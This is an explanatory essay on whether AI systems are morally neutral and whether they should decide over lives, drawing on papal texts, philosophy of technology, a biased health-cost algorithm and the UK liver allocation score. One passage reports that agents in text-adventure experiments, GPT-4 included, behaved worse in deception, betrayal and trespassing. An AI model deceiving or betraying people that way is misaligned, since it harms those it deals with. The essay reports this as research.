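# Should AI decide over human lives, and can it be morally neutral?

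## Two claims: AI is not neutral, and it should not decide over lives

Hospitals, courts, insurers and armies use computer systems to help decide who receives an organ, who waits for trial in jail, whose claim an insurer pays, and what a missile hits. Critics of this practice claim that such a system is never morally neutral, because it always reflects somebody's judgement about what matters. They also claim that a decision over a human life must stay with a person who can answer for it. The two claims usually appear together, but the second does not follow from the first, and the disagreements are easier to understand when the claims are kept separate.

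Suppose a hospital has one free place on a scarce treatment and two patients who need it. Without the treatment, the woman has an 80 percent chance of dying within three months and the man has a 20 percent chance. With it, she would probably gain four years and he would probably gain fifteen. A program that ranks patients by urgency would put the woman first, while one that ranks them by years gained would put the man first. Even if both programs predicted perfectly, their rankings would differ because they measure different things, and no further fact about the two patients would settle which measure the hospital should use.

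Suppose the hospital ranks patients by years of life gained, so the man gets the place and the woman dies. Who decided that? Programmers wrote the formula, probably on advice from doctors. A manager bought the software, and a doctor on duty read the list and called the name at the top. Each of them did something that led to her death, but quite possibly nobody ever compared her with him.

This was a *consequential decision*, one that changes someone's life, liberty, health, income or legal standing. The program is a *decision-support system*, which recommends, scores or ranks while a person formally decides. It is *value-laden*, meaning that it contains or depends on judgements about what matters, in this case whether years count for more than urgency. The opposing view, the *neutrality thesis*, is that a technology has no moral value of its own and that only its uses and users can be good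 or bad. *Delegation* means letting a system's output settle a decision that a person would otherwise make, so whether the hospital delegated this one depends on what the doctor did with the list.

### The Pope's two arguments

The fullest recent statement of both claims is *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) that Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved, had already laid much of the groundwork. The two differ partly in rank. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* explains that the earlier text was a departmental document, while an encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching.

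Leo argues against neutrality in paragraphs 102 to 105. His reason is that technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it", a point he makes five times by the count of Vincent Miller, a theologian writing in Commonweal. Broken into steps, with the 2025 note filling in the middle ones, the argument runs like this:

1. People devise, finance, regulate and use every AI system.
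2. In doing so they set its goals, choose its means and build in some picture of the human beings it will deal with.
3. Those choices depend on judgements about what matters.
4. The choices shape what the system does, so its results carry the judgements along.
5. A thing whose results carry such judgements is not morally neutral.
6. Therefore no AI system is morally neutral.

The first three steps are hard to deny. The dispute is mostly over the fifth, because a defender of neutrality such as the philosopher Joseph Pitt can accept that people had values when they built a thing and still deny that the thing itself has values.

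The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because Leo does not hold that AI is evil or that it is a moral actor. Catholic writers still call it a tool. In *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican newspaper, Andrea Tornielli (2025) takes the first lesson of the 2025 note to be that AI performs tasks and does not think. This is consistent with AI not being neutral, since the hospital's ranking program does not think about fairness but still puts years ahead of urgency every time it runs. The encyclical does reject the idea that the morality of a tool depends only on how people use it. Miller points out that "use" is only one of Leo's concerns, and he quotes paragraph 117, where Leo says the key issue is the vision underlying a technology.

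Paragraph 198 holds the second argument, against entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines. It needs the idea of a *moral agent*, a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Put together with what Leo and the 2025 note hold about machines, the reasoning comes to this:

1. A decision to kill, or one that nobody can undo, calls for moral judgement and for someone who accepts responsibility for it.
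2. Only a moral agent can supply those.
3. No machine is a moral agent.
4. If people entrust the decision to a machine, no moral agent makes it.
5. Therefore people may not entrust such a decision to a machine.

On the third step, the Vatican note says that a person is "truly a moral agent" and a machine is not. Leo adds in paragraph 99 that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". The fourth step needs closer scrutiny, because a commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will pick its own target has also made a decision, and so has a hospital board that adopts a formula. Anyone defending the ban has to explain why those earlier human decisions don't count, or don't count enough.

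How far the ban reaches is not entirely clear either. On weapons, the 2025 note repeats Francis's rule that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." It is just as strict about treatment decisions, which it says doctors should never delegate to AI. Its wording is narrower on the hospital's question of who gets treated. There it condemns the use of AI to choose patients "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency", so a ranking by urgency might be allowed. On systems that score people by their past behaviour, it calls only for caution about delegating judgements, though it adds that no algorithm may shut out mercy or the hope that a person can change.

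Leo's speeches since then have been broader in scope. Presenting the encyclical on 25 May, in his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he spoke of autonomous weapons but also of algorithms that block people's access to healthcare, employment and security on the basis of prejudiced data. He concluded that AI needs to be "disarmed", by which he meant freed from purposes that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. On 28 August, speaking to public administration scholars in his *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”* (2026), he listed among today's serious problems that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". He did not say which decisions, but given his audience, the phrase could easily include those about hospital places and welfare payments, which is much more than paragraph 198 covers.

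### Which steps need theology

The argument against neutrality needs hardly any. An atheist can accept that companies finance software and that their priorities end up in it.

The argument against delegation relies more heavily on religion, at least as the Vatican presents it. The 2025 note bases human worth on being created in the image of God. It describes the moral agent as someone whose conscience calls him or her to love what is good, and it quotes Francis's contrast between a machine, which makes a "technical choice", and human beings, who can decide in their hearts. A secular reader who sets all this aside can still hold that people have a standing that limits what others may do to them, and that someone should have to answer for a death.

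In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, a June 2026 essay for Oxford's AI ethics blog, Edward Harcourt argues that what is left doesn't need doctrine to support it. He borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's idea that human beings matter to one another through habits of response that come before any theory. People give each other names rather than numbers, treat a dead body with solemnity although no intelligence remains in it, and don't regard one another as food. None of this, he argues, presupposes God. He also makes the point about judgement in secular terms. A machine that destroyed humanity to make paperclips, he says, would be clever but not intelligent, because it couldn't assess what is worth doing. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the hospital case. The habits Harcourt describes show that the woman who died mattered, but not that a program wronged her in a way that a committee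 using the same formula would not have.

Dmitrijs Kravcenko objects, in *SSE Riga Associate Professor Dmitrijs Kravcenko on §99 of Magnifica Humanitas*, that Leo is far too certain that AI systems have no experiences. In paragraph 98 Leo grants that even their designers understand them only in part, and that they are more "cultivated" than "built", but in the next paragraph he rules out any inner life. Against this, Kravcenko cites Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who reported at the May presentation finding internal states in language models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Olah added that he did not know what this meant.

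If Kravcenko is right that the question is open, this weakens the case for the ban less than one might expect. Having experiences does not qualify a being to decide over lives, since a dog has experiences and nobody would let it allocate treatment. The argument requires that machines cannot act for moral reasons and answer for the result, and that could be true even of a system that feels something. An open question does weaken Leo's own defence, because he attributes machines' lack of understanding to their lack of an emotional, relational and spiritual life.

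### The missing premise

Even if AI cannot be morally neutral, that does not settle who should decide. Judges bring their own views about crime and punishment to their cases, and a written triage protocol gives priority to either urgency or expected years of life, just as a triage program does. If having values disqualified a decision-maker, no one could choose which patient to treat, so the hospital could not treat either one.

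In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Gregory Kaebnick adapts Plato's question of whether good things are good because God chooses them. Whatever one believes about God, he argues, a thing would not become good because an AI chose it. This is a useful reply to anyone who assumes the option at the top of an AI's list is right because the AI ranked it first. But the same is true of a surgeon's choice, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the surgeon.

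To get from "not neutral" to "must not decide", the argument therefore needs another premise, one that is true of machines but not of judges and protocols. One candidate is that decisions over lives require the judgement to see what is particular about a case, and that machines lack it. This is at least partly a claim about ability, so better machines could make it false. Another is that having a machine decide a person's fate wrongs her by violating her dignity, even if the decision is correct. Evidence about accuracy is irrelevant to this premise, but it is hard to say what the wrong consists in.

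The remaining possible reason for a ban is responsibility. If a system causes a wrong and nobody can fairly be blamed, there is a *responsibility gap*, and one might forbid delegation to prevent it. The 2025 note also says that it becomes hard to determine who is responsible when a system's workings are obscure. It responds with a set of conditions: the human decision-makers must hold ultimate responsibility, there must be accountability at each stage, the algorithms must be trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, and the organisations using them must remain answerable for the consequences. It adds that those who follow a system's results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". This is in some tension with a ban, because if the people who delegate remain responsible, there is no gap, and the reason for forbidding delegation has to come from judgement or dignity.

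### Four positions

Since the claims are independent, a person can accept both, either or neither.

| | Machines may settle some decisions over lives | People must settle them |
|---|---|---|
| AI is neutral | A hospital manager who sees the program as a measuring instrument and wants the most accurate one | An officer who regards every weapon as inert and every killing as the act of whoever ordered it |
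| AI is not neutral | A health economist who would sooner have values written down and tested than leave them in a tired doctor's head | Leo XIV, and the Vatican in *Antiqua et Nova* |

The manager and the Pope are the familiar opponents. The officer is more surprising, because here the neutrality thesis supports the ban. If only users can be good or bad, the tool cannot take any of the blame, and a user who acts as though it could is evading responsibility. The 2025 note itself quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev's view that shifting responsibility from man to machine is unworthy.

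The health economist accepts every step of Leo's first argument but draws the opposite lesson, that if AI will contain values anyway, it is better to put them where people can inspect them. Leo replies in paragraph 107 that "a more moral AI is not enough" if a few people determine its morality. But that objection is only to who writes the formula, so the economist could have the public write it and remain as willing to delegate as before. Harcourt doubts that remedy because people can agree on something bad or trivial, and because disagreement about how to live may be worth keeping. He would spread control over AI so widely that no single set of voices drowns out the rest.

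### Degrees of delegation

People can delegate a decision to a machine to different degrees. At the lowest, the system only gives advice, such as a score that a doctor weighs along with everything else she knows. Under human approval, the system proposes a particular action, and nothing happens until someone agrees. Under supervision, the system acts unless a person stops it. Under full autonomy, the system acts without human involvement once it is switched on. An *autonomous weapon*, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, falls into this last group. So does an implanted defibrillator, which detects a deadly heart rhythm and delivers a shock without a doctor's approval. Hardly anyone objects to the defibrillator, so people's objection to the weapon can't be only that it acts autonomously in a matter of life and death.

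A system may have more influence over decisions than its official place on this range suggests. Suppose 200 patients are waiting for admission and a program shows the doctor only its top ten. She approves every admission personally, but the program has already ruled out the 190 people she never saw. Even among the ten, she may fall into *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Harcourt fears that deferring to AI will gradually weaken people's practical judgement, even though an uncritical "human in the loop" remains in place.

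For this reason, many who oppose delegation ask for more than a human signature. They usually call for *meaningful human control*, which means that a decision responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands it. The doctor who calls the top name without knowing whether the list ranks patients by urgency or by years of life does not have this control. Governments have been arguing for years at the weapons talks in Geneva about how much of it a weapon needs.

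## Is technology morally neutral? The case for and against

Pope Leo XIV argues that AI is not neutral because people build their judgements into it. Philosophers have argued since long before the encyclical about whether built-in judgements make a technology non-neutral, mostly using bridges, dams and guns as examples.

According to the neutrality thesis, objects are neither morally good nor bad, though the people who use or sell them can be. Somebody can use a kitchen knife to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. An anti-personnel landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child, and may do so years after the war has ended. Most people would call the mine bad, but not the knife. Supporters of the thesis would say they are wrong about the mine, which is only metal, plastic and explosive, even if the army that laid it and the firm that sold it are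 wicked.

People assume that technology is morally neutral more often than they argue for it. In *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), the philosopher Sybren Heyndels cites Noam Chomsky's remark that a hammer doesn't care whether it is used to build a house or crush a skull. He also cites the mathematician Hannah Fry's point that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. The one elaborate defence of neutrality he finds is Joseph Pitt's "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014).

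### What "neutral" can mean

Someone who calls a technology neutral may mean that it contains no values, that it serves good and bad ends equally well, or that its designers are not to blame for what happens. Much of the debate goes wrong because people confuse these claims, refuting one and thinking they have refuted another.

One argument for neutrality is that technology can serve different ends. *On Guns and other Devices* describes the American gun lobby's view of guns as innocent means, "equally useful to defend and to take life". Anyone can test such a claim by listing what an object is good for. A knife serves different ends, but a landmine does not, because it can do little except injure people or frighten them away. This does not show that a landmine contains a value, since a landslide also harms people and nobody attributes values to the rock.

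If all values are in people rather than objects, they are also in the people who designed the mine, so designers don't escape blame. Even so, people often use the neutrality thesis as an excuse. OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023) criticizes people who call AI neutral and then demand laws about its use rather than its design. A later posting of the essay, *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024), says that "The design of any technology is a moral act." Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) gives the most serious example. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that he had dealt only with the technical side of buildings. He later admitted to exploiting "the technician's often blind devotion to his task".

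Pitt makes the opposite accusation, that people find values in machines because they want something other than themselves to blame. In his view, "You can't blame the machine." Miller replies that people can also escape blame by denying that machines have values, as arms dealers do when they call their products neutral tools. Both accusations are probably true of some people, but neither helps establish whether a landmine contains values.

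### Pitt's challenge

Pitt first says what he takes a value to be: an endorsement, by a person or a group, of some state of affairs they prefer, which motivates them to act. Miller reconstructs the argument that follows:

1. If artefacts contain values in any non-trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. It is not possible to do so.
3. Therefore artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

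To support the second step, Pitt challenges the most famous example in the field. Langdon Winner had argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses built unusually low overpasses across the Long Island parkways to keep out buses, and with them the black New Yorkers who needed buses to reach the beaches. Pitt asks where the racism can be seen. The blueprint gives the height of the overpass as a number, but it also gives the depth of the roadbed as a number, and nothing on the paper marks one of them as a human value. In the finished road, Pitt sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" Similarly, a person who took a landmine apart would find a casing, a charge and a pressure plate, but would not find malice among the parts.

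Pitt also makes what Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call the argument from too many values. Every artefact results from many decisions, each reflecting somebody's values, and people then value the finished thing for different reasons. His example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, his own university, which the president values for prestige and the players for a career. In the case of the mine, the general wanted to hold a border, the finance ministry wanted something cheap, and the engineer was proud of a fuse that never failed. A villager living behind the border may be grateful for the mine. Pitt would say that picking any one of these as the mine's own value is arbitrary.

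In a passage that Costa and Andrade quote, Pitt calls the denial that artefacts contain values a very strong claim, and says he has mainly been defending a weaker one: even if artefacts did embody human values, there would be too many for the point to be significant. The weaker claim is harder to refute, because Pitt can accept that the makers' values shaped every part of the mine. He says the same is true of anything people decide to make, so it tells us nothing in particular about mines. An opponent therefore has to find a value in the artefact and show that it tells us more than we already knew about what the makers wanted.

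### Heyndels's answer: look at what it is for

Heyndels reads Pitt as holding that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, so a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute him. But it would prove only that *some* artefacts can be value-laden, and the rest may still be neutral. Leo needs more than this, because he concludes that no AI system is neutral. The landmine example can't establish that, since every AI system might turn out to be neutral, like the knife.

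Heyndels defends Pitt's first step against critics who object that values in technology often go unnoticed. He replies that values count as identifiable if someone competent can identify them. A programmer might be able to tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. Heyndels objects instead to the second step, in which Pitt looks for values in a physical object. He argues that artefacts are more than physical objects because somebody made them to do something. A mine that fails to explode is a dud, but a complete account of its mass, shape and chemistry would not include this fact, since a thing can only fail if it has a function.

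Researchers discover functions by ordinary means. Biologists worked out what hearts are for, and historians dispute what Moses intended, which would be pointless if there were nothing to discover. Heyndels thinks we have identified a moral value in an artefact if its makers intended it for something cruel and people have mostly used it that way. This value can change over time because it depends on use as well as origin. He does not always require an intention, however. He discusses a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, and suggests that such a product goes against fairness even if nobody meant it to.

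This partly meets Pitt's challenge. A historian who wants to know what a mine is for will look in an archive, and Pitt can say that the values she finds there are the general's. Even after learning that a mine's function is to maim, she still has to judge for herself whether maiming is wrong. Costa and Andrade doubt that Pitt would accept Heyndels's reasoning, and they think critics don't need it. Critics can condemn an artefact's purpose, or the way it works, without first locating a value inside it.

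That seems the better reply, because Pitt's demand for properties like colour and weight would also rule out the existence of duds and money. As Miller points out, a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people collectively believe it is, but it remains one even if an individual disagrees.

### Overpasses and sea dikes

Historians have disputed Winner's account of the overpasses, but most philosophers treat it as a thought experiment that works even if Moses was innocent. Its main strength is that the overpass can keep people out without anyone being racist. The driver whose bus won't fit means no harm, and neither does the highway department that maintains the bridge. If only users can be good or bad, it is hard to say who the bad user is. The mine raises the same problem after a ceasefire, when the soldier who buried it has gone home and the farmer who steps on it is not using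 it.

Pitt can still answer that the badness was in the decisions Moses and the general made. He also argues that the overpasses would have excluded nobody if manufacturers had responded with lower buses. According to Miller, Winner thinks it matters whether the troublesome feature belongs to a whole type of technology or only to certain specimens. Overpasses in general don't keep people from the beach, but anti-personnel mines of this type do explode when someone steps on them.

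Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, quoted by Costa and Andrade, argue that an artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and its designed properties can achieve or contribute to that value in suitable circumstances. On their view, the value depends on human purposes, but people want it for its own sake. They compare a knife with a sea dike. The knife's function is to cut, which is separate from any good the cutting does. The dike's function is to protect against flooding, which is hard to distinguish from the value it serves, safety from flooding.

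Whether the landmine is morally neutral depends on how its function is described. If its function is to injure people, the injury is the harm, and the mine is the dike's opposite. A general would say that its function is to keep an enemy off a piece of ground, perhaps in a just defence, which makes it a means to other ends, like the knife. Pitt's complaint about arbitrary choices therefore applies here too. The best answer is probably that a fence also keeps people off the ground, but the mine does so by blowing off their feet, and its designers chose that method as well.

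Van de Poel and Kroes have a good reply about the buses. They distinguish the value a designer intends, the value the artefact embodies, and the value people realise by using it. A dike embodies safety even if no storm comes for a century. Similarly, if the buses were lower, the overpasses would no longer exclude anyone, but Moses would still have built them to do so.

### Tools that make things cheap

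David Morrow instead asks who is to blame for the results. John Danaher explains the argument in a 2017 post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Roughly, Morrow counts technology as neutral if it has bad consequences only when users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. He argues that it isn't neutral, because it makes some actions easier, which tempts even decent people to take them.

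In his first, harmless example, a woman who lives three hours from New York goes to her local theatre because a Broadway show would take nine hours of her day. A fast train cuts that to five, and she starts going to Broadway. Industrial fishing gear also changes what people choose to do, but with worse results. Each crew finds it easy to catch a little more, and the fish population collapses although no crew wanted that. One could tell a similar story about mines. Suppose two neighbouring countries each want only to be safe, and mines are far cheaper than border guards. Both bury thousands, and afterwards neither can farm the mined land.

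One might object that the fishermen are to blame. Morrow replies that there is nothing wrong with wanting a good catch, and that inventors have no right to assume that everyone will be a saint. Danaher, however, thinks that a fisherman who knows what his catch contributes to deserves some blame. He seems right, but this barely weakens Morrow's argument, since the gear would still help to explain why so many people did the blameworthy thing at once.

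The more serious difficulty is that incentives can change without anyone designing the change. A run of mild winters that kept the harbours free of ice would also encourage overfishing, but nobody would say that the weather contains values. Morrow has shown that technology is not neutral in its effects. That matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to allow mines, but Pitt can still say that mines contain no values. Technology's effects can also be good. As the IEET post notes, cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce the kind of agreements that fishermen break.

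### Miller's answer: values that outlast their makers

Miller objects that if a value is an endorsement that motivates somebody, Pitt has ruled out values in objects by definition. He prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He then proposes a sufficient condition: an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

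This answers Pitt about the two numbers on the blueprint. The depth of the roadbed has an engineering reason but, if Winner is right, the only reason for the low clearance was to keep buses out. Similarly, a mine fuse that responds to the weight of a foot has no reasonable justification other than harming people. Less blatant cases are harder to judge. Many cities have benches with bars between the seats. Miller thinks the bars are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on the benches, but the council can say they are armrests. Somebody has to decide which justifications are reasonable, and that takes judgement about values as well as about the design. Miller accepts this and compares it to observation in science, which also needs theory. Without theory, he says, the discovery of the electron would have been a report about water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

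His reply to the charge of triviality is stronger. He argues that values built into objects last. Attitudes to race in America changed enormously after Moses built his overpasses, but the overpasses stayed. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing it now would mean digging much of it up. Software can be just as hard to change. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks. The people who wrote such systems have usually left, and their successors are afraid to remove code whose purpose they don't know.

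A mine can go on working as a general and his government once wanted it to, even after the general has repented and the government has signed a peace treaty. We could not learn this by asking the makers. Laws and customs also persist, but clearing a minefield takes much longer than repealing a law, which a parliament can do in an afternoon.

Miller is less convincing when he argues that the neutrality thesis has dangerous consequences. He relies on Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces had extra chambers for speed, no ornament, and no means of keeping one person's ashes apart from another's. If such things were neutral, Miller says, they would need to have good uses as well as bad ones, and an engineer would have to weigh those uses before refusing to build. But Pitt's view doesn't require a gas chamber to have any good uses. Pitt says the evil was in the people who planned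 it, and he can tell the engineer to refuse simply because nobody could want one for a decent purpose. Miller's argument works only against someone who thinks every technology serves good and bad ends equally well.

### When the artefact selects the action

A mine does not choose between options when it explodes, even if no person is making a decision at that moment. Pitt's defence of neutrality depends on this point, because he ties values to decisions, and objects such as mines and bridges make none. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) argues that this defence fails for AI, concentrating on artificial agents, which pursue a goal without a person directing each step. An agent ranks the available options and picks the highest to bring about the state of affairs that is its goal. It therefore seems to have a value by Pitt's own definition, which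 requires a preferred state of affairs and something that motivates action.

They don't think a system embodies a moral value just by behaving well. It needs an internal model of morality that ranks its options. A cash machine shows customers their correct balance, but it doesn't embody honesty in their sense, because nobody has given it a representation of honesty.

As evidence, they cite experiments that Pan and colleagues ran in 2023 on 134 text-based adventure games, in which the player chooses what happens next. One game rewards the player for eliminating a villain called Sir Percy Renfrew, so an agent trained only to collect achievements has an incentive to shoot him. The researchers gave one such agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. It scored each possible action for immorality, and a bad score made the agent less likely to choose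 that action. With the conscience, the agent behaved better in ten categories of wrongdoing but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also tested GPT-4 with and without an instruction to behave morally. With the instruction, it behaved better in every category except deception, where it did very slightly worse.

A neutralist could accept all of this. The experiments show that designers can make a system's choices more moral, and Pitt never denied that designers can influence what their products do. The comparison is also odd because Swoboda and Lauwaert treat the agent without a conscience as the value-free version, even though it ranks options too. It puts shooting Renfrew near the top because its ranking counts winning but not his life. If pursuing a goal brings in values, that agent already has some.

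Their test also gives a strange result for the hospital program that ranks patients by years of life gained. The program has a formula but no model of fairness or any other ethical concept, so the test appears to group it with the cash machine. Van de Poel and Kroes's conditions handle it better. If the designers built the program to save as many years of life as possible, and it can help do that, then it embodies the judgement that years of life are what count. The older arguments about dikes may be more useful than the new one about agents for the systems that hospitals and courts use to rank people.

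Danaher sets a higher bar than choosing between options. For most of history, he writes in the IEET post, a technology had no effect until a person made and used it, so there was always someone to praise or blame. That would change if technology developed preferences and values *of its own* and acted on them. In 2017 he wrote, "We are almost there, but not quite." AI agents can now carry out long tasks unsupervised, but this doesn't settle whether the goals they pursue are their own or their makers'.

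A neutralist will object here. A thermostat acts to reach a target temperature, but few people would credit it with values. It lacks endorsement, the part of Pitt's definition that requires somebody to care about the outcome. A defender of Pitt can say that an agent playing an adventure game lacks it too, however many options it has, and that only the people who set its goal endorse that goal. Pitt himself argued this way about facial recognition in 2023. Costa and Andrade report his view that the biases of such programs come from the programmers, who trained them with biased instructions and data.

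They reply that the programmers may not have been biased. People can make every decision fairly and still produce software that recognises white faces better than black ones, because of something in the data that none of them noticed. Pitt then couldn't trace the result back to a prejudiced person's values. He might instead call the program defective, like a bridge that falls down. But the police who buy it will go on misidentifying black people more often than white people, and it would be odd to call the product neutral just because nobody intended the bias.

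### Is a reflection just another neutral tool?

Antón Barba-Kay, who wrote *A Web of Our Own Making*, makes the opposite criticism of Leo, that the encyclical has not rejected the neutral-tool view at all. According to Summarised Essays' summary of his essay *Should the Lion Lie Down With the Electric Lamb?*, he objects to Leo's reason for denying neutrality, which is that technology takes on the characteristics of the people behind it. If a technology only reflects its creators, then all that matters is whether they are good or bad, and the technology itself is still a passive instrument, as neutralists claim.

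He is right that Leo and Pitt are closer than they look. Both hold that the values originally come from people, and Pitt could agree with nearly everything in Leo's argument except the word "neutral". But they give different practical advice. Someone who thinks only use matters will look at the doctor who read the hospital's list. On Leo's account, one must also look at whoever chose, paid for and approved the formula. And if Miller is right about how long values last in objects, "reflection" is a poor word, because a minefield, unlike a reflection, remains after the person walks away.

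According to Summarised Essays, Barba-Kay himself holds that digital technology changes the people who use it. Factories imposed discipline from outside, with time clocks and assembly lines, while digital products reshape desires and attention from within. People notice that they can't find their way without GPS only after they have lost the ability, so advice to use the technology in moderation comes too late. The same thing would have happened even if the engineers behind GPS navigation had excellent values. If he is right, checking the makers' values will miss some of the harm.

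This resembles the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that a gun makes the person carrying it a potential gunman. Miller's objection to Verbeek, that the same object affects people differently, also applies to Barba-Kay. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was "like becoming a superhero", and he knew that sooner or later he would fire it. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service in a non-combat job, and to him it felt like "a heavy broomstick". Perhaps doctors who work from a ranked list gradually come to see their patients as ranks, or perhaps the list has little effect on how most of them see their patients. Someone would have to study the doctors to find out, because we couldn't learn this from reading the program's code or interviewing its designers.

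## How value judgements enter a system that scores or ranks people

The people who build a scoring system face choices that their data can't settle. Most builders start with records of past patients, defendants or borrowers, including what eventually happened to each one. They fit a formula that links the early facts about a person to the later outcome, then use it to give new people a number, such as their chance of dying within a year. They can use statistics to measure how well the formula predicts that outcome, but they still have to decide whether it was the right outcome to predict and how high the number should be before anyone acts on it. If the formula makes more mistakes about one group than another, they also have to decide which mistakes matter most.

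### Predicting cost when the question is need

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This happened because the algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they would be. Cost was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. It is a natural choice, since sick people usually cost more and insurers already have the bills. But Black patients have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients.

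Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and costs $7,000. A formula that predicts cost will rank the first woman higher, and it will be right about the cost. The second woman needs extra help at least as much, but she ranks lower because she has gone without care.

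*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that remedying the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

More accurate predictions would not have solved the problem, because a perfect forecast of spending would still have put the second woman below the first. The builders had to change the target from spending to illness. Even then, somebody has to decide whether to measure illness by diagnoses, hospital admissions or pain, and whether help should go to the sickest patients or to those who would gain most from it.

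### Who gets the liver

British transplant doctors had to choose between need and gain when they designed a national system for allocating livers. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and centres picked patients by estimated need. In 2013 a working group began comparing alternatives. The group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation.

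Ranking by need puts first whoever would die soonest without a transplant. Ranking by utility puts first whoever would live longest with one. The group recommended a third measure, benefit, which combines them:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Researchers built a statistical model for each of the two estimates that are subtracted to calculate benefit, then simulated the effects of the different rankings on a separate set of patients. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. This result is factual, but it supports ranking by benefit only for someone who already shares the aims the working group had to pursue. A group that wanted young and old to have an equal chance of a liver might have run the same simulation and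 chosen a different ranking.

Since March 2018, the UK has used the resulting Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the waiting list, though super-urgent patients and some others come first. For each liver from a donor who has died by brain-stem criteria, a computer scores every eligible patient using 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood tests, and six about the donor. The hospital treating the highest scorer gets the first offer.

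The score counts survival only up to five years, and this limit can change who comes first. Some limit is reasonable, since predictions become less reliable the further they go beyond the period for which doctors have followed patients. *Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation*, a separate proposal, also used five years, and its simulation suggested that ranking by benefit would save over 2,000 life-years annually.

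In the example of the hospital with one free place, the woman would live for three months without treatment and for four years and three months with it, a gain of four years. The man would live for two years without treatment and seventeen with it, a gain of fifteen. He ranks first if the hospital counts whole lifetimes. If it counts only the next five years, his gain falls to three years, because he would have lived for two of those five anyway. Her gain is still four years, so she ranks first. The order changes even though the hospital still ranks by years gained and its predictions about both patients are the same.

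Something similar happened with livers. Researchers modelled the score using the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom doctors at the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023, together with representative synthetic data. By UKELD, the standard British measure of severity, the younger and older patients were equally ill. Their scores were far apart:

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
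|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Five years is about 1,826 days, so both age groups come fairly close to the maximum after a transplant. A 30-year-old gets no credit for the decades she might live beyond those five years. Nearly all of the difference in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which is more than three times as long for younger patients as for equally ill older ones.

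These predictions are factual claims that may be wrong, whereas the five-year limit is a choice about what to count. The waiting-list records may be a poor guide because nobody can find out how long a patient who received a liver would have lived without it. If the predictions are right, older patients are in more danger, and a ranking by urgency would favour them too. But the urgency measures used in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries do not put older patients ahead.

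The consequences were severe for some younger patients. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient charities, quotes the finding that the score can predict more benefit for older people who fall below the minimum criteria for the waiting list than for many younger people with very urgent disease. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Specialists Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) also objected, calling for transparency in a letter to The Lancet titled *Implausible algorithm output in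 UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

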